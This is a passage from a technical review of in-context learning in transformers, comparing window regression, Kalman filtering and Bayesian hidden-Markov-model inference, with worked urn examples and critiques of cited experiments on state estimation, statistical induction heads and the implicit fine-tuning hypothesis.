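To see how close the match was, Vladarean and colleagues computed the cosine between $PSq$ and $PSPg$ for windows of four, using averages of $S$ and $g$ over 16,000 sequences. It was 0.88 for diagonal transition matrices and 0.93 for randomly rotated ones. They also tested whether the extra vector $p$ corrects the error that remains at $q$. The cosine between that error, after preconditioning, and $PSp$ was −0.99 in both settings, which they interpret as a sign that $p$ does correct it. Methods that add such correction vectors to conjugate gradients already exist. They call these tests preliminary.

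The cosines are weaker evidence than they appear. Averaging $S$ and $g$ over systems makes $A$ and $-A$ cancel, so the average product of observations an odd number of steps apart is zero. With the checkerboard weights, all the vectors compared then have only two nonzero entries out of four and lie in the same plane, where two random directions have a cosine of at least 0.88 about one time in six. The averaging also removes the relation between neighbouring observations, which differs in sign between systems and has to be learned by the layer from each prompt. A stronger test would compute the cosines separately for each sequence, where $g$ has four nonzero entries and the direction of the second step varies.

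## Whether trained transformers estimate a latent state

Window regression predicts the next observation directly from earlier ones, without estimating the latent state that produced them. A rival hypothesis is that a trained transformer's activations contain an estimate of the current state and that the transformer computes its prediction from that estimate, as a Kalman filter does.

The two accounts coincide unless the state changes. In regression, the weight vector $w$ can be treated as a constant latent state that each example measures along a different direction. Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, point out that ridge regression gives the best estimate of this state if the prior and the noise are Gaussian. The Kalman filter reaches the same estimate one example at a time. The mesa-layer's update of its inverse matrix is also the filter's covariance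 update for measurement noise of variance 1.

### One stored system or a new system in every prompt

If every training sequence comes from the same system, training can store in the weights everything a Kalman filter needs, including the transition matrix and the gain. The model then needs the prompt only to estimate the current state.

If each prompt comes from a new system, the network has to identify the system and estimate its state from the same observations. The best possible forecast averages the forecasts of separate Kalman filters, one for every system that the training distribution allows, and gives more weight to systems that fit the prompt well. This is much harder than forecasting with a stored system, and success with a stored system is no evidence that a network can do it.

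### What attention can represent

Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, constructed a softmax attention layer that approximates the filter for one known linear system. Each token holds an earlier state estimate and the observation from the same time. From each token, the layer computes the estimate that the filter would produce next:

$$\tilde h_i=(A-LC)\,\hat h_{i-1}+L\,x_{i-1}.$$

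Here $L$ is the filter's settled gain multiplied by $A$. In the running example, where the state's coefficient is 0.9, $A-LC$ is 0.627 and $L$ is 0.273. The layer then averages the last $H$ candidates:

$$\hat h_t=\sum_{i=t-H+1}^{t}\alpha_{i,t}\,\tilde h_i,\qquad \alpha_{i,t}\propto\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\|\tilde h_i-\tilde h_t\|^2\big).$$

The newest candidate, $\tilde h_t$, is the one the filter would use. Goel and Bartlett prove that a large enough $\beta$ keeps the layer's estimate within any chosen distance of the filter's at all times. For the running example with $H=10$ and a tolerance of 0.01, their bound requires a $\beta$ of about 1.3 million. At that $\beta$, an older candidate gets noticeable weight only if it almost equals the newest one.

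The value matrix therefore does the filtering, and the attention weights only need to preserve its result. With $H=1$ there is nothing to average, so the layer equals the filter exactly. The construction feeds the layer's own state estimates back in as inputs, whereas an ordinary transformer receives only the observations. The construction shows that softmax is compatible with filtering, but Goel and Bartlett leave the question of what solution training finds to later work.

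Akram and Vikalo describe the system in the prompt instead of encoding it in the weights. The prompt starts with the transition matrix and the noise covariances, then alternates between measurement vectors $c_t$ and readings $x_t=c_t\cdot h_t+\delta_t$. Because each reading is a single number, the matrix inverse in the filter becomes a division. Every step then needs only multiplications, divisions, transpositions and weighted sums. Akyürek and colleagues had already shown that a transformer head can approximate these operations.

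The resulting program processes the readings one after another, using 17 operations for each, so 40 readings take 680 operations. Akram and Vikalo trained a network with only 32 layers, so the program shows what a deep enough transformer could compute but doesn't explain how their network worked.

### Training on a single system

This case includes the June 2026 proof by Sattar and colleagues that the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network approximates the Kalman state estimate at the minimum of the training loss. They also show that if the training sequence is long enough, then with high probability every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum.

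The result depends on the width of the hidden layer. Apart from a small truncation error, the matrix that maps the window to forecasts of the next several observations has rank equal to the state's dimension. A hidden layer of exactly that width must encode the state estimate in some coordinates, while a layer as wide as the window could copy the window instead.

In simulations with 10,000 training steps and windows of ten, the best linear map from the hidden layer explained 99.9% of the variance of the Kalman estimates for random four-dimensional systems. It explained 99.5% for a model of an underwater vehicle and 98% for an aircraft, but only 82% for one of the aircraft's ten coordinates. The training loss did not reliably indicate the state's dimension. The average loss was lowest at the true width of 4, but the difference between that loss (0.618) and the loss at a width of 7 (0.621)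 was far smaller than the variation between runs.

*Model-Free Neural Filtering* (Liu, Walker and Jain, 2026) compares larger networks with classical filters on five nonlinear systems. Each network had about 100,000 parameters and was trained on a single system, using stretches of 100 time steps, then tested on 500 steps, or 200 for the quadrotor. The classical filters had the equations and noise levels, while the networks had only data. The table gives root-mean-square errors in the state, excluding outlying trajectories. Mamba-2 is a recurrent state-space model that updates a hidden memory at each step.

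| System | Best classical filter | GPT-2 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object re-entering the atmosphere | 0.626 | 0.759 | 0.631 |
| Target tracked by direction only | 180.9 | 225.7 | 177.8 |
| Lorenz 96 (chaotic) | 0.048 | 0.099 | 0.052 |
| Pendulum with several links | 0.080 | 0.233 | 0.092 |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.287 | 16.4 | 5.70 |

Liu and colleagues attribute Mamba-2's lead over GPT-2 to its recursive updates, which resemble those of a filter. This explanation is plausible for models of this size and sequences longer than those in training, but they do not claim that Mamba-2 outperforms GPT-2 at other scales. The networks were trained with the true states as targets, so their accuracy shows that they can estimate a state when trained to do so. It does not show that networks learn to estimate states when trained only to predict observations.

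### New systems in every prompt

In *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?*, Balim, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model to predict the outputs of 20,000 linear systems. Each system had a ten-dimensional state and five-dimensional observations, and each sequence lasted 50 time steps. On 1,000 new systems, the transformer's error fell to that of a Kalman filter given the exact system after about 20 observations.

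Their regression baseline used only the last two observations, so it could not match the filter even with unlimited data. A longer window might have come closer, but after 20 observations, a window of four gives plain least squares only 16 examples to fit 20 coefficients per output, which is too few to determine them. If the transformer uses regression, it must therefore use what the training systems have in common as well as the prompt.

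The training systems have a lot in common. Balim and colleagues drew the entries of each transition matrix between 0 and 1, then rescaled the matrix so that its largest eigenvalue was 0.95. Before rescaling, such a matrix has one eigenvalue near 5 and the others are typically no larger than about 1, so rescaling leaves the others mostly below about 0.2. As a result, only one pattern in the state lasts more than a few steps. All ten coordinates have the same sign in this pattern, and it looks similar from system to system. The weights can therefore store part of the filter even though every test system is new.

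The transformer did worse on systems with upper-triangular transition matrices whose diagonal entries were between −0.95 and 0.95. Balim and colleagues attribute this to the systems' longer memory, but their greater variety may also contribute.

Three further tests changed the conditions:

- **Correlated noise.** When each noise term was a sum of five successive random draws, the transformer beat a Kalman filter that ignored the correlation. A filter that included the recent draws in its state would be optimal again, so the transformer had learned the correlation but had not surpassed filtering.
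- **A change of system.** When a new system took over after 50 observations, the error jumped and needed about 50 more to recover. Half of the examples in the prompt still came from the old system by then, so the recovery suggests that the network gives older observations less weight.
- **Different noise levels.** Accuracy fell when the test noise differed from the training noise, especially when it was stronger. If both noise variances grow by the same factor, the whole sequence merely gets larger and the filter's coefficients stay the same. A network that had learned either filtering or least squares in general form would not get worse relative to the filter.

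Balim and colleagues also prove that the transformer's excess error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{MT}$ for $M$ training systems and sequences of length $T$. Tang, Ildiz and colleagues extend this approach to Mamba-type models in *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026). They note that earlier work on in-context learning in such models assumed i.i.d. sequence elements. Both guarantees compare the trained network with the best network of its own type, which is not necessarily close to a filter.

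Akram and Vikalo varied how much information about the system the prompt contained. The states had eight dimensions, and the prompts had up to 40 readings, each with a new random measurement vector. This rules out the window regression from the previous section. The next measurement vector has mean zero, so the next reading is uncorrelated with every past reading, and the best fixed combination of past readings always predicts zero. To do better, the network has to combine the readings with their measurement vectors.

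To identify the procedure, Akram and Vikalo measured the mean squared difference between the transformer's forecasts and those of several algorithms:

| Information in the prompt | Closest algorithm |
|---|---|
| Whole system, transition matrix between the identity and a random orthogonal matrix | Kalman filter |
| Whole system, stable transition matrix | Stochastic gradient descent for short prompts, Kalman filter for longer ones |
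| No noise covariances | Almost unchanged |
| No transition matrix or noise covariances, 8 dimensions | Stochastic gradient descent |
| No transition matrix or noise covariances, 2 dimensions | Approaches a Kalman filter that has the whole system |

The difference between eight and two dimensions is unsurprising, because an 8×8 matrix has 64 entries to infer from at most 40 readings, while a 2×2 matrix has only four. Akram and Vikalo compare the two-dimensional case to the dual Kalman filter, which alternates between estimating the state and estimating the transition matrix.

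The resemblance to gradient descent is weak evidence about which algorithm the transformer uses. The gradient descent baseline starts from zero with a learning rate of 0.01, so if the state were constant, its estimate would have covered on average only 18% of the distance to the state after ten readings. A transformer close to this baseline may just be forecasting values near zero, as any sensible method does when it has little information. The other regression baselines all assume a constant state, so a transformer that merely favoured recent readings would also have moved away from them.

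### What would tell the accounts apart

Any two networks that reach the lowest possible squared error make the same forecasts on the training distribution, even if they compute them differently. Determining whether a network estimates a latent state therefore requires examining its internal computation or testing it on data unlike its training data.

Probe results are hard to interpret here because the Kalman state estimate for a given linear system is nearly a linear function of the recent observations, if the window is long enough. In the running example, less than 1% of the older forecast remains after ten observations. A linear probe can therefore recover the state estimate from any layer that stores the last ten observations, even if the network never uses such an estimate.

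A transformer can also represent the state by storing past observations. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) studied one-layer transformers on nonlinear systems whose observations reveal only part of the state. They describe attention as gathering delayed observations that together determine the state, and a feed-forward network as then predicting the next step. For linear systems, they found that a single softmax head on its own smooths too much because its weights cannot be negative. Predicting a pure oscillation, for example, requires a weight of −1 on the second-to-last observation.

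A probe trained on many systems would be a stricter test. The weights that turn a window of observations into a state estimate differ between systems, so no single linear probe could compute the estimate from stored observations. The test would require a shared coordinate system for the states, because the observations alone do not determine one.

Researchers could test whether the network uses the estimate by changing it. Suppose they find the stored forecast of the state in the running example and raise it by 1. If the network passes its estimate forward as the Kalman recursion does, the next forecast should rise by 0.627 and the one after by 0.393. If it recomputes each forecast from the observations, later forecasts should not change. That result would rule out the recursion but not state estimation, because the network might still compute the filter's estimate from the observations at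 every position.

Missing readings offer a behavioural test of whether the network estimates a latent state as a filter does. When a reading is missing, a filter skips the correction and multiplies its last forecast by 0.9. A regression fitted to complete windows would multiply it by about 0.627 if it treated the gap as a reading of zero. The network would need to see some gaps in training to recognise them, so the informative tests use patterns of gaps that were not in the training data.

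Performance on short contexts mainly reflects what the weights already store. If the system is stored, a filter can use the first reading to forecast the second as 0.45 times the first, while a regression fitted to the prompt has no complete example until the second reading arrives. If the system is new, both methods forecast poorly at first. Akram and Vikalo found that predictions resemble regression with small models and short contexts, and filtering with large models and long contexts. This difference may come from how much information and capacity the network has rather than from a switch between algorithms.

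### Attention layers designed as filters

Some researchers build filtering into the attention layer. *Robust Filter Attention* (Racioppo, 2026) treats each token as a noisy observation of a latent state. The layer uses learned dynamics to carry every past observation forward to the present, then averages the results, weighting each by its expected reliability.

This treats the observations as independent evidence, but their errors as estimates of the current state are correlated. For example, neither an observation from five steps ago nor one from six steps ago reflects the last five disturbances to the state. Exact filtering has to account for this overlap. Racioppo acknowledges that the layer overstates its precision, and does so more as the context grows.

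*Dynamical Kernel Attention* (Racioppo, October 2026) reduces the problem. The earlier layer assumes no prior knowledge of past states, so it treats even a very old observation as a measurement of the present state. The new layer assumes that past states follow the system's long-run distribution, so older observations provide less information about the present state. The new layer still adds up this information token by token.

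The formulas in that paper give the following totals of information for the running example. Information means the inverse variance that the readings add to what the long-run distribution provides, and one fresh reading adds 1.

| Readings | Exact filter | Dynamical Kernel Attention | Robust Filter Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.81 | 5 |
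| 10 | 2.29 | 3.49 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.29 | 3.82 | 100 |

The new layer's total levels off, and Racioppo proves that it can exceed the exact value but never fall below it. The overcount also distorts the estimate, because the sum gives too much weight to old readings that largely repeat each other. If the layer starts from the long-run distribution and does not adjust its weights to the content of the tokens, its total implies an error variance of 0.21, but the actual variance is about 0.50. That is no better than using the latest reading alone, while the exact filter achieves 0.30. Training can partly compensate by adjusting the noise parameters, but Racioppo says they then no longer describe the physical noise.

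The one-step predictor makes a similar mistake with correlated examples, which is why their effective context length is short.

Racioppo trained small language models on contexts of 512 tokens and tested them on up to 8,192. At 512 tokens, perplexity was 27.6 with the new layer and 27.7 with the old one. At 8,192 tokens, it had fallen to 25.3 with the new layer and risen to 30.0 with the old one. Better counting of evidence explains only part of this difference, because the new layer can also leave its estimate unchanged when the evidence is weak. Removing that option raised the new layer's perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 25.6 to 32.4. Each figure comes from a single training run.

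Recursive updating avoids the overcount. In the running example, an exact filter turns information $J$ from earlier readings into

$$1+\frac{0.81\,J}{1+0.19\,J}$$

after the next reading, so it discounts all the old evidence together before adding the new. Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, built a layer that applies this kind of update to each component of the state separately. They showed that the updates can be grouped and computed in parallel, so the number of successive stages grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. They contrast their layer with MesaNet, whose least-squares objective assumes a latent state that does not move.

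## Hidden Markov models and other discrete sequences

The linear systems of the last three sections produce vectors, but text is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so a forecast is a probability for each possible next token. If a hidden state generates the tokens, the best forecast is generally no longer a linear function of past observations.

### Counting transitions

In a Markov chain, the next token depends only on the current one, through a table of transition probabilities. If every prompt comes from a new chain, a model has to estimate this table from the prompt. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on this task, mostly with two or three different tokens and with tables drawn uniformly at random. The best estimate of the probability that token $j$ follows token $i$ is then

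$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where $c_{ij}$ counts how often $j$ has followed $i$ in the prompt, $N_i$ is the number of transitions out of $i$, and $k$ is the size of the vocabulary. In the sequence A, B, B, A, B, A, the token B has followed A both times, so after the final A the estimate for B is 3/4. A model that only counted single tokens would see three of each and predict 1/2.

Counting is also a form of regression. If each token is represented by a one-hot vector, the inner product of two tokens is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. After one gradient step from zero on the summed risk, the prediction is $\eta\sum_i x_{i+1}(x_i\cdot x_t)$, which adds up the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one and gives $\eta\,c_{ij}$. The step size is again a problem, because the correct value is $1/N_i$, which changes from token to token. Least squares divides by $N_i$ and returns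 the observed frequencies. With a penalty of strength $k$ that pulls the table towards equal probabilities, it returns exactly the optimal estimate above. For observed Markov chains, Bayesian prediction is therefore the same computation as regression on neighbouring pairs.

Edelman and colleagues prove that two attention layers can do the counting. The first layer copies the previous token into each position. The second attends to every position whose previous token matches the current token. Softmax normalization supplies the factor $1/N_i$, which linear attention lacks. The circuit is an induction head that averages over all earlier matches instead of picking one, and they call it a statistical induction head. In their trained two-layer models, the attention patterns matched this construction. One-layer models never reached the correct solution.

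The circuit formed in stages. The models first predicted equal probabilities, then used the counts of single tokens in the prompt, and after a long plateau switched rapidly to counting pairs. The single-token solution seems to delay the correct one, since models learned much faster from chains in which single-token counts carried no information.

Edelman and colleagues explain the order of events with a simplified model that has no softmax. Its first training step moves the second layer towards matching identical tokens, but doesn't move the first layer towards favouring the previous token. The first layer receives a useful signal only after the second layer has started to match. Along the way, the first layer also puts spurious weight on tokens three, five or seven places back, as it did in the real transformers. This is probably because, in a chain with two possible tokens where neighbours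 tend to differ, tokens three places apart also tend to differ, while tokens two places apart tend to agree.

Transformers with three heads per layer also learned chains in which the next token depends on the previous two, and they went through one more stage in doing so. Models with a single head per layer did no better than a method that counts pairs of tokens.

A single linear attention layer is harder to analyse on discrete sequences than on regression. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that contain several separate chains of zeros and ones with a shared transition table, where the model predicts the last token of a new chain. The paper derives the best predictor in an enlarged set of parameters, but proves that finding attention weights that realise it is NP-hard in general. This result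 concerns computing exact weights in the worst case, and training may still find good ones. For deeper models, the paper identifies weights that perform preconditioned gradient descent on the squared error and several linear objectives at once.

### The forward recursion

In a hidden Markov model, the tokens themselves need not form a Markov chain. A hidden state $s$ emits a token $z$ with probability $C(s,z)$ and then changes to state $s'$ with probability $A(s,s')$. The filter for this model is the forward recursion. It keeps a belief $\pi_t(s)$, the probability of each current state given the first $t$ tokens, and updates it with each new token:

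$$\pi_{t+1}(s')=\frac{\sum_s \pi_t(s)\,C(s,z_{t+1})\,A(s,s')}{\sum_s \pi_t(s)\,C(s,z_{t+1})}.$$

The forecast for the next token is $p_t(z)=\sum_s\pi_t(s)\,C(s,z)$.

The two urns from the start of the report become a hidden Markov model if the person drawing the balls sometimes changes urns. One urn holds 90% red balls and the other 90% blue. The person starts with either urn at even odds and, after each draw, switches to the other with probability 0.1. If the first ball is red, the belief in the red urn rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the possible switch lowers it to 0.82. The forecast for a second red ball is $0.82\times0.9+0.18\times0.1$, or about 0.76. Two orderings of the same four balls give these forecasts for red:

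| Balls drawn | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red, blue, blue | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Blue, red, red, blue | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

After three draws, both sequences contain two red balls and one blue, but the forecasts are 0.47 and 0.78. After four draws, the forecasts are 0.24 and 0.43, even though the last ball is the same color in both sequences. If the person never switched urns, the draws would be exchangeable and both forecasts after four draws would be 0.5.

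An attention layer without positional information computes the same output for both four-ball sequences, because they have the same last token and the same collection of earlier tokens. Its best single answer, averaged over the possible orders, is 0.30.

Positional information lets the layer give recent balls more weight. Suppose each red ball adds $\ln 9$ to the log-odds of the red urn, each blue ball subtracts it, and the weight on a ball is multiplied by 0.8 with every later draw. This weighted sum gives forecasts of 0.29 and 0.47, fairly close to the exact values. They aren't exact because the possibility of a switch limits how certain the belief can become, and a plain sum has no such limit.

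A causal mask also reveals order once there are two layers. If the first layer computes the share of red balls so far at each position, the shares are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 for the first sequence and 0, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5 for the second. A second layer that averages these shares gets 0.79 and 0.42, so it can tell the sequences apart without position encoding.

### The Dual Filter

The forward recursion handles one token after another, while a transformer layer updates all positions together. Chang and Mehta derived an algorithm that makes the same forecasts in the second way. They start by writing the forecast as a weighted sum over past tokens:

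$$p_T(z)=\text{constant}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}U_{t-1}\cdot e(z_t).$$

Here $e(z_t)$ is a vector that encodes the token, and the weight $U_{t-1}$ may depend on the tokens before it. In the urn example, $e$ is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The third ball shifts the forecast by 0.17 if the first two were both red, but by 0.25 if they were red then blue. A linear filter must use the same weight in both cases.

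To find the weights, Chang and Mehta turn prediction into an optimal control problem, in which inputs to a system are chosen to minimize an objective function. The system runs backwards in time, carrying the quantity to be predicted from the end of the sequence to the beginning, with the weights $U$ as the control inputs. They prove that their objective function equals the mean squared error of the forecast, so the weights that minimize it give the best forecast.

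The formula for the best $U_t$ contains the belief $\pi_t$, which is what the algorithm is supposed to compute. Chang and Mehta make use of this circularity. For a given token sequence, they define a map $\mathcal N$ that takes a guess for the beliefs at all positions and returns a new guess, and they show that the true beliefs satisfy

$$\pi=\mathcal N(\pi).$$

To apply the map, the algorithm runs the backward equation

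$$y_t(s)=\sum_{s'}A(s,s')\,y_{t+1}(s')+\big(2C(s,z_{t+1})-1\big)\,u_t,$$

where $y_T$ is the function to be predicted and each $u_t$ comes from the control formula with the current guess in place of $\pi_t$. The new belief at position $t$ follows from the average of $y_0$ over the starting distribution, minus the inputs $u_0,\dots,u_{t-1}$. After a single red ball, that average is 0.5 and $u_0$ is −0.256, which gives the forecast of 0.756 from the table.

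The Dual Filter applies this map repeatedly. Its first guess for each position uses only that position's own token, like the embedding at the bottom of a transformer. Each repetition then produces a new vector for each position, as a transformer layer does. After the last repetition, the emission table $C$ converts the beliefs into token probabilities. Chang and Mehta tested the method with 384 states and sequences of 256 tokens, sizes they took from a small transformer. They ran six repetitions and compared the forecasts with those of the forward recursion.

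The Dual Filter resembles a transformer only in form. It needs the starting distribution and both probability tables, and it has no procedure for learning them. Chang and Mehta say they do not aim to model a transformer, and note that a transformer has no counterpart to the transition table. They also trained a small transformer on data from hidden Markov models. It performed about as well as the Dual Filter when only a few tokens were likely to come next, but comparatively poorly on other hidden Markov models. These included the 384-state test, in which the states follow a fixed cycle and an exact filter can identify the state after about six tokens.

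### Learners that fit only the past

In-context learning of a new hidden Markov model has to recover the tables from the prompt as well. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, studied how much this depends on the training objective. They point out that the usual next-token loss,

$$\sum_{t}-\log p(z_{t+1}\mid z_1,\dots,z_t),$$

is the length of a "prequential" code, which compresses each item with a model fitted to the items before it. A short code requires good predictions from the first few items onwards, and this favours simple rules over ones that merely fit the past.

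For comparison, they trained a transformer with the same architecture to return the label of an example already in its context. They also used stochastic gradient descent to fit an ordinary network from scratch to the context alone. On regression tasks with independent examples, the transformer trained on past examples did worse than the prequential transformer with short contexts and equally well with long ones.

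The hidden Markov models had 20 states and 50 tokens, and the test models had not appeared in training. A learner fitted to past examples needs inputs and labels, but a sequence contains only tokens. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore used each token's time index as its input, giving the pairs $(1,z_1),(2,z_2),\dots,(n,z_n)$. They gave all three learners these pairs and had them predict the token at time $n+1$. Only the prequential transformer generalised, and it did so at every context length.

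Much of this failure comes from the choice of pairs. In the urn example, the recast task is to learn the colour as a function of the draw number, and a perfect memory of the first hundred draws does not determine draw 101. The useful information is in how each token relates to its neighbours. Fitting the pairs $(z_t,z_{t+1})$ would also minimise an error on past data, and for a Markov chain it works because it amounts to counting transitions. The in-context optimisers of von Oswald and colleagues also fit neighbouring pairs. The experiment therefore shows that the recast task's choice of pairs fails on dependent data, which is not evidence against the gradient descent hypothesis.

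The objective did not guarantee good results by itself, either. On the original token sequences, two Mamba state-space models predicted better than the transformer.

### When the rule changes partway

A simple kind of latent state is one that changes only once. In the setting of Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, one linear rule generates the data up to an unknown time and another rule takes over afterwards. The data are vectors of numbers, but the unknown is discrete, as in a hidden Markov model. The best forecast averages over every possible change point $k$:

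$$\hat y_t=\sum_{k}\alpha_k(t)\,m_k(t).$$

Here $m_k(t)$ is the ridge regression forecast from the data after $k$, and the weight $\alpha_k(t)$ is the probability that the change happened at $k$, given the data so far. Each new observation raises the weights of the change points whose forecasts predicted it well. The formula combines the two accounts by using regression within each segment and Bayesian updating across the possible segments.

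Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer can approximate this average to any fixed accuracy with a constant number of layers. The number of attention heads grows with the number of possible change points, so a model given the exact change point needs far fewer heads.

They then trained GPT-2-style transformers on prompts of 30 regression examples, with the change somewhere between the 10th and the 20th, and tested them with the change at the 12th. A transformer given only this range closely tracked the Bayesian average. At the change, its error jumped to almost ten times the baseline because it still used the old rule, and it took several more examples to recover. When a transformer was given the exact time in advance, its error rose only to about the baseline, since it dropped the old rule at once but had no data yet on the new one. On sequences from linear dynamical systems, a transformer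 without information about the change also tracked the corresponding Bayesian average.

When the second rule was nearly the negative of the first, a transformer given the change point did even better by reusing the old data with the sign reversed. These models therefore learn to do more than discard old examples. However, the comparisons are between prediction errors, so they do not establish that the networks compute the weights $\alpha_k$.

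### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The same kind of averaging underlies an older account of in-context learning. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, model the pretraining text as a mixture of hidden Markov models. Each document has a latent concept $\theta$, which selects one of them. A model that predicts such text well has to infer the concept from the tokens so far:

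$$p(z_{t+1}\mid z_{1:t})=\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid z_{1:t})\,p(z_{t+1}\mid z_{1:t},\theta).$$

On this account, in-context learning is the first factor becoming more concentrated as the prompt grows. The tokens do not need to be independent given the concept, because the second factor can be a forecast computed by a full forward recursion.

Suppose that the person switches urns with probability 0.1 in half of all prompts and with probability 0.5 in the other half, where the colours are then as random as coin tosses. After four red balls, the probability that the prompt is of the first type is 0.80, and in that case the next ball is red with probability 0.81. The overall probability of red is therefore $0.80\times0.81+0.20\times0.5$, or about 0.75.

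*Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) points out that a finite number of such models can be merged into one hidden Markov model. In the example, the merged model has four states, one for each combination of urn and prompt type, with no transitions between the types. A single forward recursion then infers the task and the current state together.

Elmoznino and colleagues object that nobody specifies the prior over concepts that a trained network uses, so one can explain almost any result afterwards by assuming a suitable prior. They also cite experiments in which networks trained on sufficiently diverse tasks behaved as if their prior were broader than the training distribution. These results count against the claim that networks match the Bayesian forecast for their own training data, but a network with the broader prior could still be doing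 Bayesian inference.

### Beliefs in the activations

The activations of trained networks provide more direct evidence. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes a transformer trained on tokens from one hidden Markov model with three states. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that occur in this process form a fractal. A linear projection of the final residual stream (the vector that each position carries from layer to layer) closely reproduced this fractal, and the match was closer when the loss was lower. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), the pattern also appears in recurrent networks, so it isn't specific to attention.

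This is stronger evidence than finding a Kalman estimate with a linear probe, because the probe can compute that estimate from stored observations. Beliefs in a hidden Markov model generally depend nonlinearly on the tokens, as the changing weights of 0.17 and 0.25 showed, so the network must have done at least part of that computation itself.

But the belief may be visible only because the network predicts well. In the urn example, the forecast for red is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the belief in the red urn, so the belief can be calculated from the forecast. A sharper test needs states that give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later tokens. The three-state experiment also used a single hidden Markov model, so it provides little evidence about how a network learns a new one from its prompt.

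### Beliefs and gradient descent are compatible

None of this evidence excludes gradient descent, because the Bayesian account specifies which forecast a network should make, and gradient steps are one way to compute it. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (Hao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) constructs a transformer that takes such steps on data with a hidden state. The prompt holds $n$ short sequences of $L$ tokens, drawn independently from the same hidden Markov model, followed by a longer test sequence. The lower layers copy the previous $L-1$ tokens into each position, doubling their reach with every layer. Each upper layer then takes one gradient step on the squared error of predicting a token from the window before it, which is window regression with tokens in place of numbers.

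In the proof, the required window length depends on how clearly tokens reveal the state. Hao and colleagues measure this clarity by a number $\gamma$, which is 0.8 for urns with 90% and 10% red balls and 0.2 for urns with 60% and 40%. The required length grows with $1/\gamma^4$, so the second pair of urns would need a window 256 times as long. This scaling is very pessimistic for the urn example, because switching alone shrinks an old ball's influence on the log-odds by at least a fifth per draw, whatever the urns contain.

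The theorem also requires the windows in the prompt to vary in every direction. One-hot windows of two or more tokens can't, because the entries for each token always add up to one. This looks fixable, since gradient descent from zero never moves in the missing directions and the forecasts don't depend on them. The result still concerns only weights that could exist. The sequences in the prompt are also independent of each other, though the tokens within each sequence are dependent.

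Hao and colleagues also trained a 16-layer transformer on data from 8,192 hidden Markov models, each with 128 states and a shared vocabulary of 16 tokens. Its accuracy rose with the number of example sequences. The hidden state could be decoded from lower layers than the identity of the hidden Markov model that generated the sequence, and attention in the upper layers depended less on token positions. This order fits their construction, which computes local features and then performs regression, but it also fits a network that first updates an estimate of the state and then uses it to identify the task.

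## What the argument says about language models

Most of the networks in the preceding experiments were trained on synthetic data, often with a new rule for every prompt. Language models are trained on text, which does not contain a stream of new regression tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues nevertheless conjectured that in-context learning in language models arises through mechanisms similar to those in their small networks. Their formal hypothesis covers transformers trained on autoregressive tasks in general, including language models.

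In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the stronger claim that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning, meaning that examples in the prompt change a language model much as further training on them would. In their account, the gradient updates the language model itself, whereas for von Oswald and colleagues it updates a small linear model that the network fits to the prompt.

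Both claims require that the architecture can implement gradient steps, that training on text produces weights that implement them, and that ordinary prompts trigger them. The weight construction for linear attention establishes only the first condition, and only for a simplified architecture.

### Attention as a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues remove the softmax and split the attention sum into two parts. One part comes from the query's own text and equals the output without any examples, $W_0q$. The other comes from the tokens $x_i$ of the examples. Together they give

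$$\Big(W_0+\sum_i (W_Vx_i)(W_Kx_i)^{\top}\Big)\,q .$$

This reverses the identity of Irie and colleagues, in which a linear layer trained by gradient descent takes the same form and the values are error signals. Here each value is $W_Vx_i$, which Dai, Sun and colleagues call a "meta-gradient" by analogy.

The formula holds for any prompt, so it doesn't require independent examples. But it also holds for random weights, so it isn't evidence that the layer reduces a loss. The derivation also doesn't establish that $W_Vx_i$ is an error signal.

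### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

The experiments used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Each prompt contained up to 32 labelled examples. For comparison, Dai, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the same examples in the same order, taking one step per example and updating only the key and value matrices. They list the shared data, order and focus on attention as similarities between the two procedures, but these follow from the design of the comparison.

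The smaller model's average accuracy was 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with examples in the prompt. Prompting therefore improved accuracy much more than fine-tuning did, although the two are supposed to work similarly. Prompting also corrected 86% of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, but some overlap is likely whenever two methods improve accuracy.

Dai, Sun and colleagues also measured how each procedure changed the output of every attention layer. The average cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes. Random changes are a weak baseline because they don't improve the model. Two changes that both help with the same task may resemble each other even if different mechanisms produce them.

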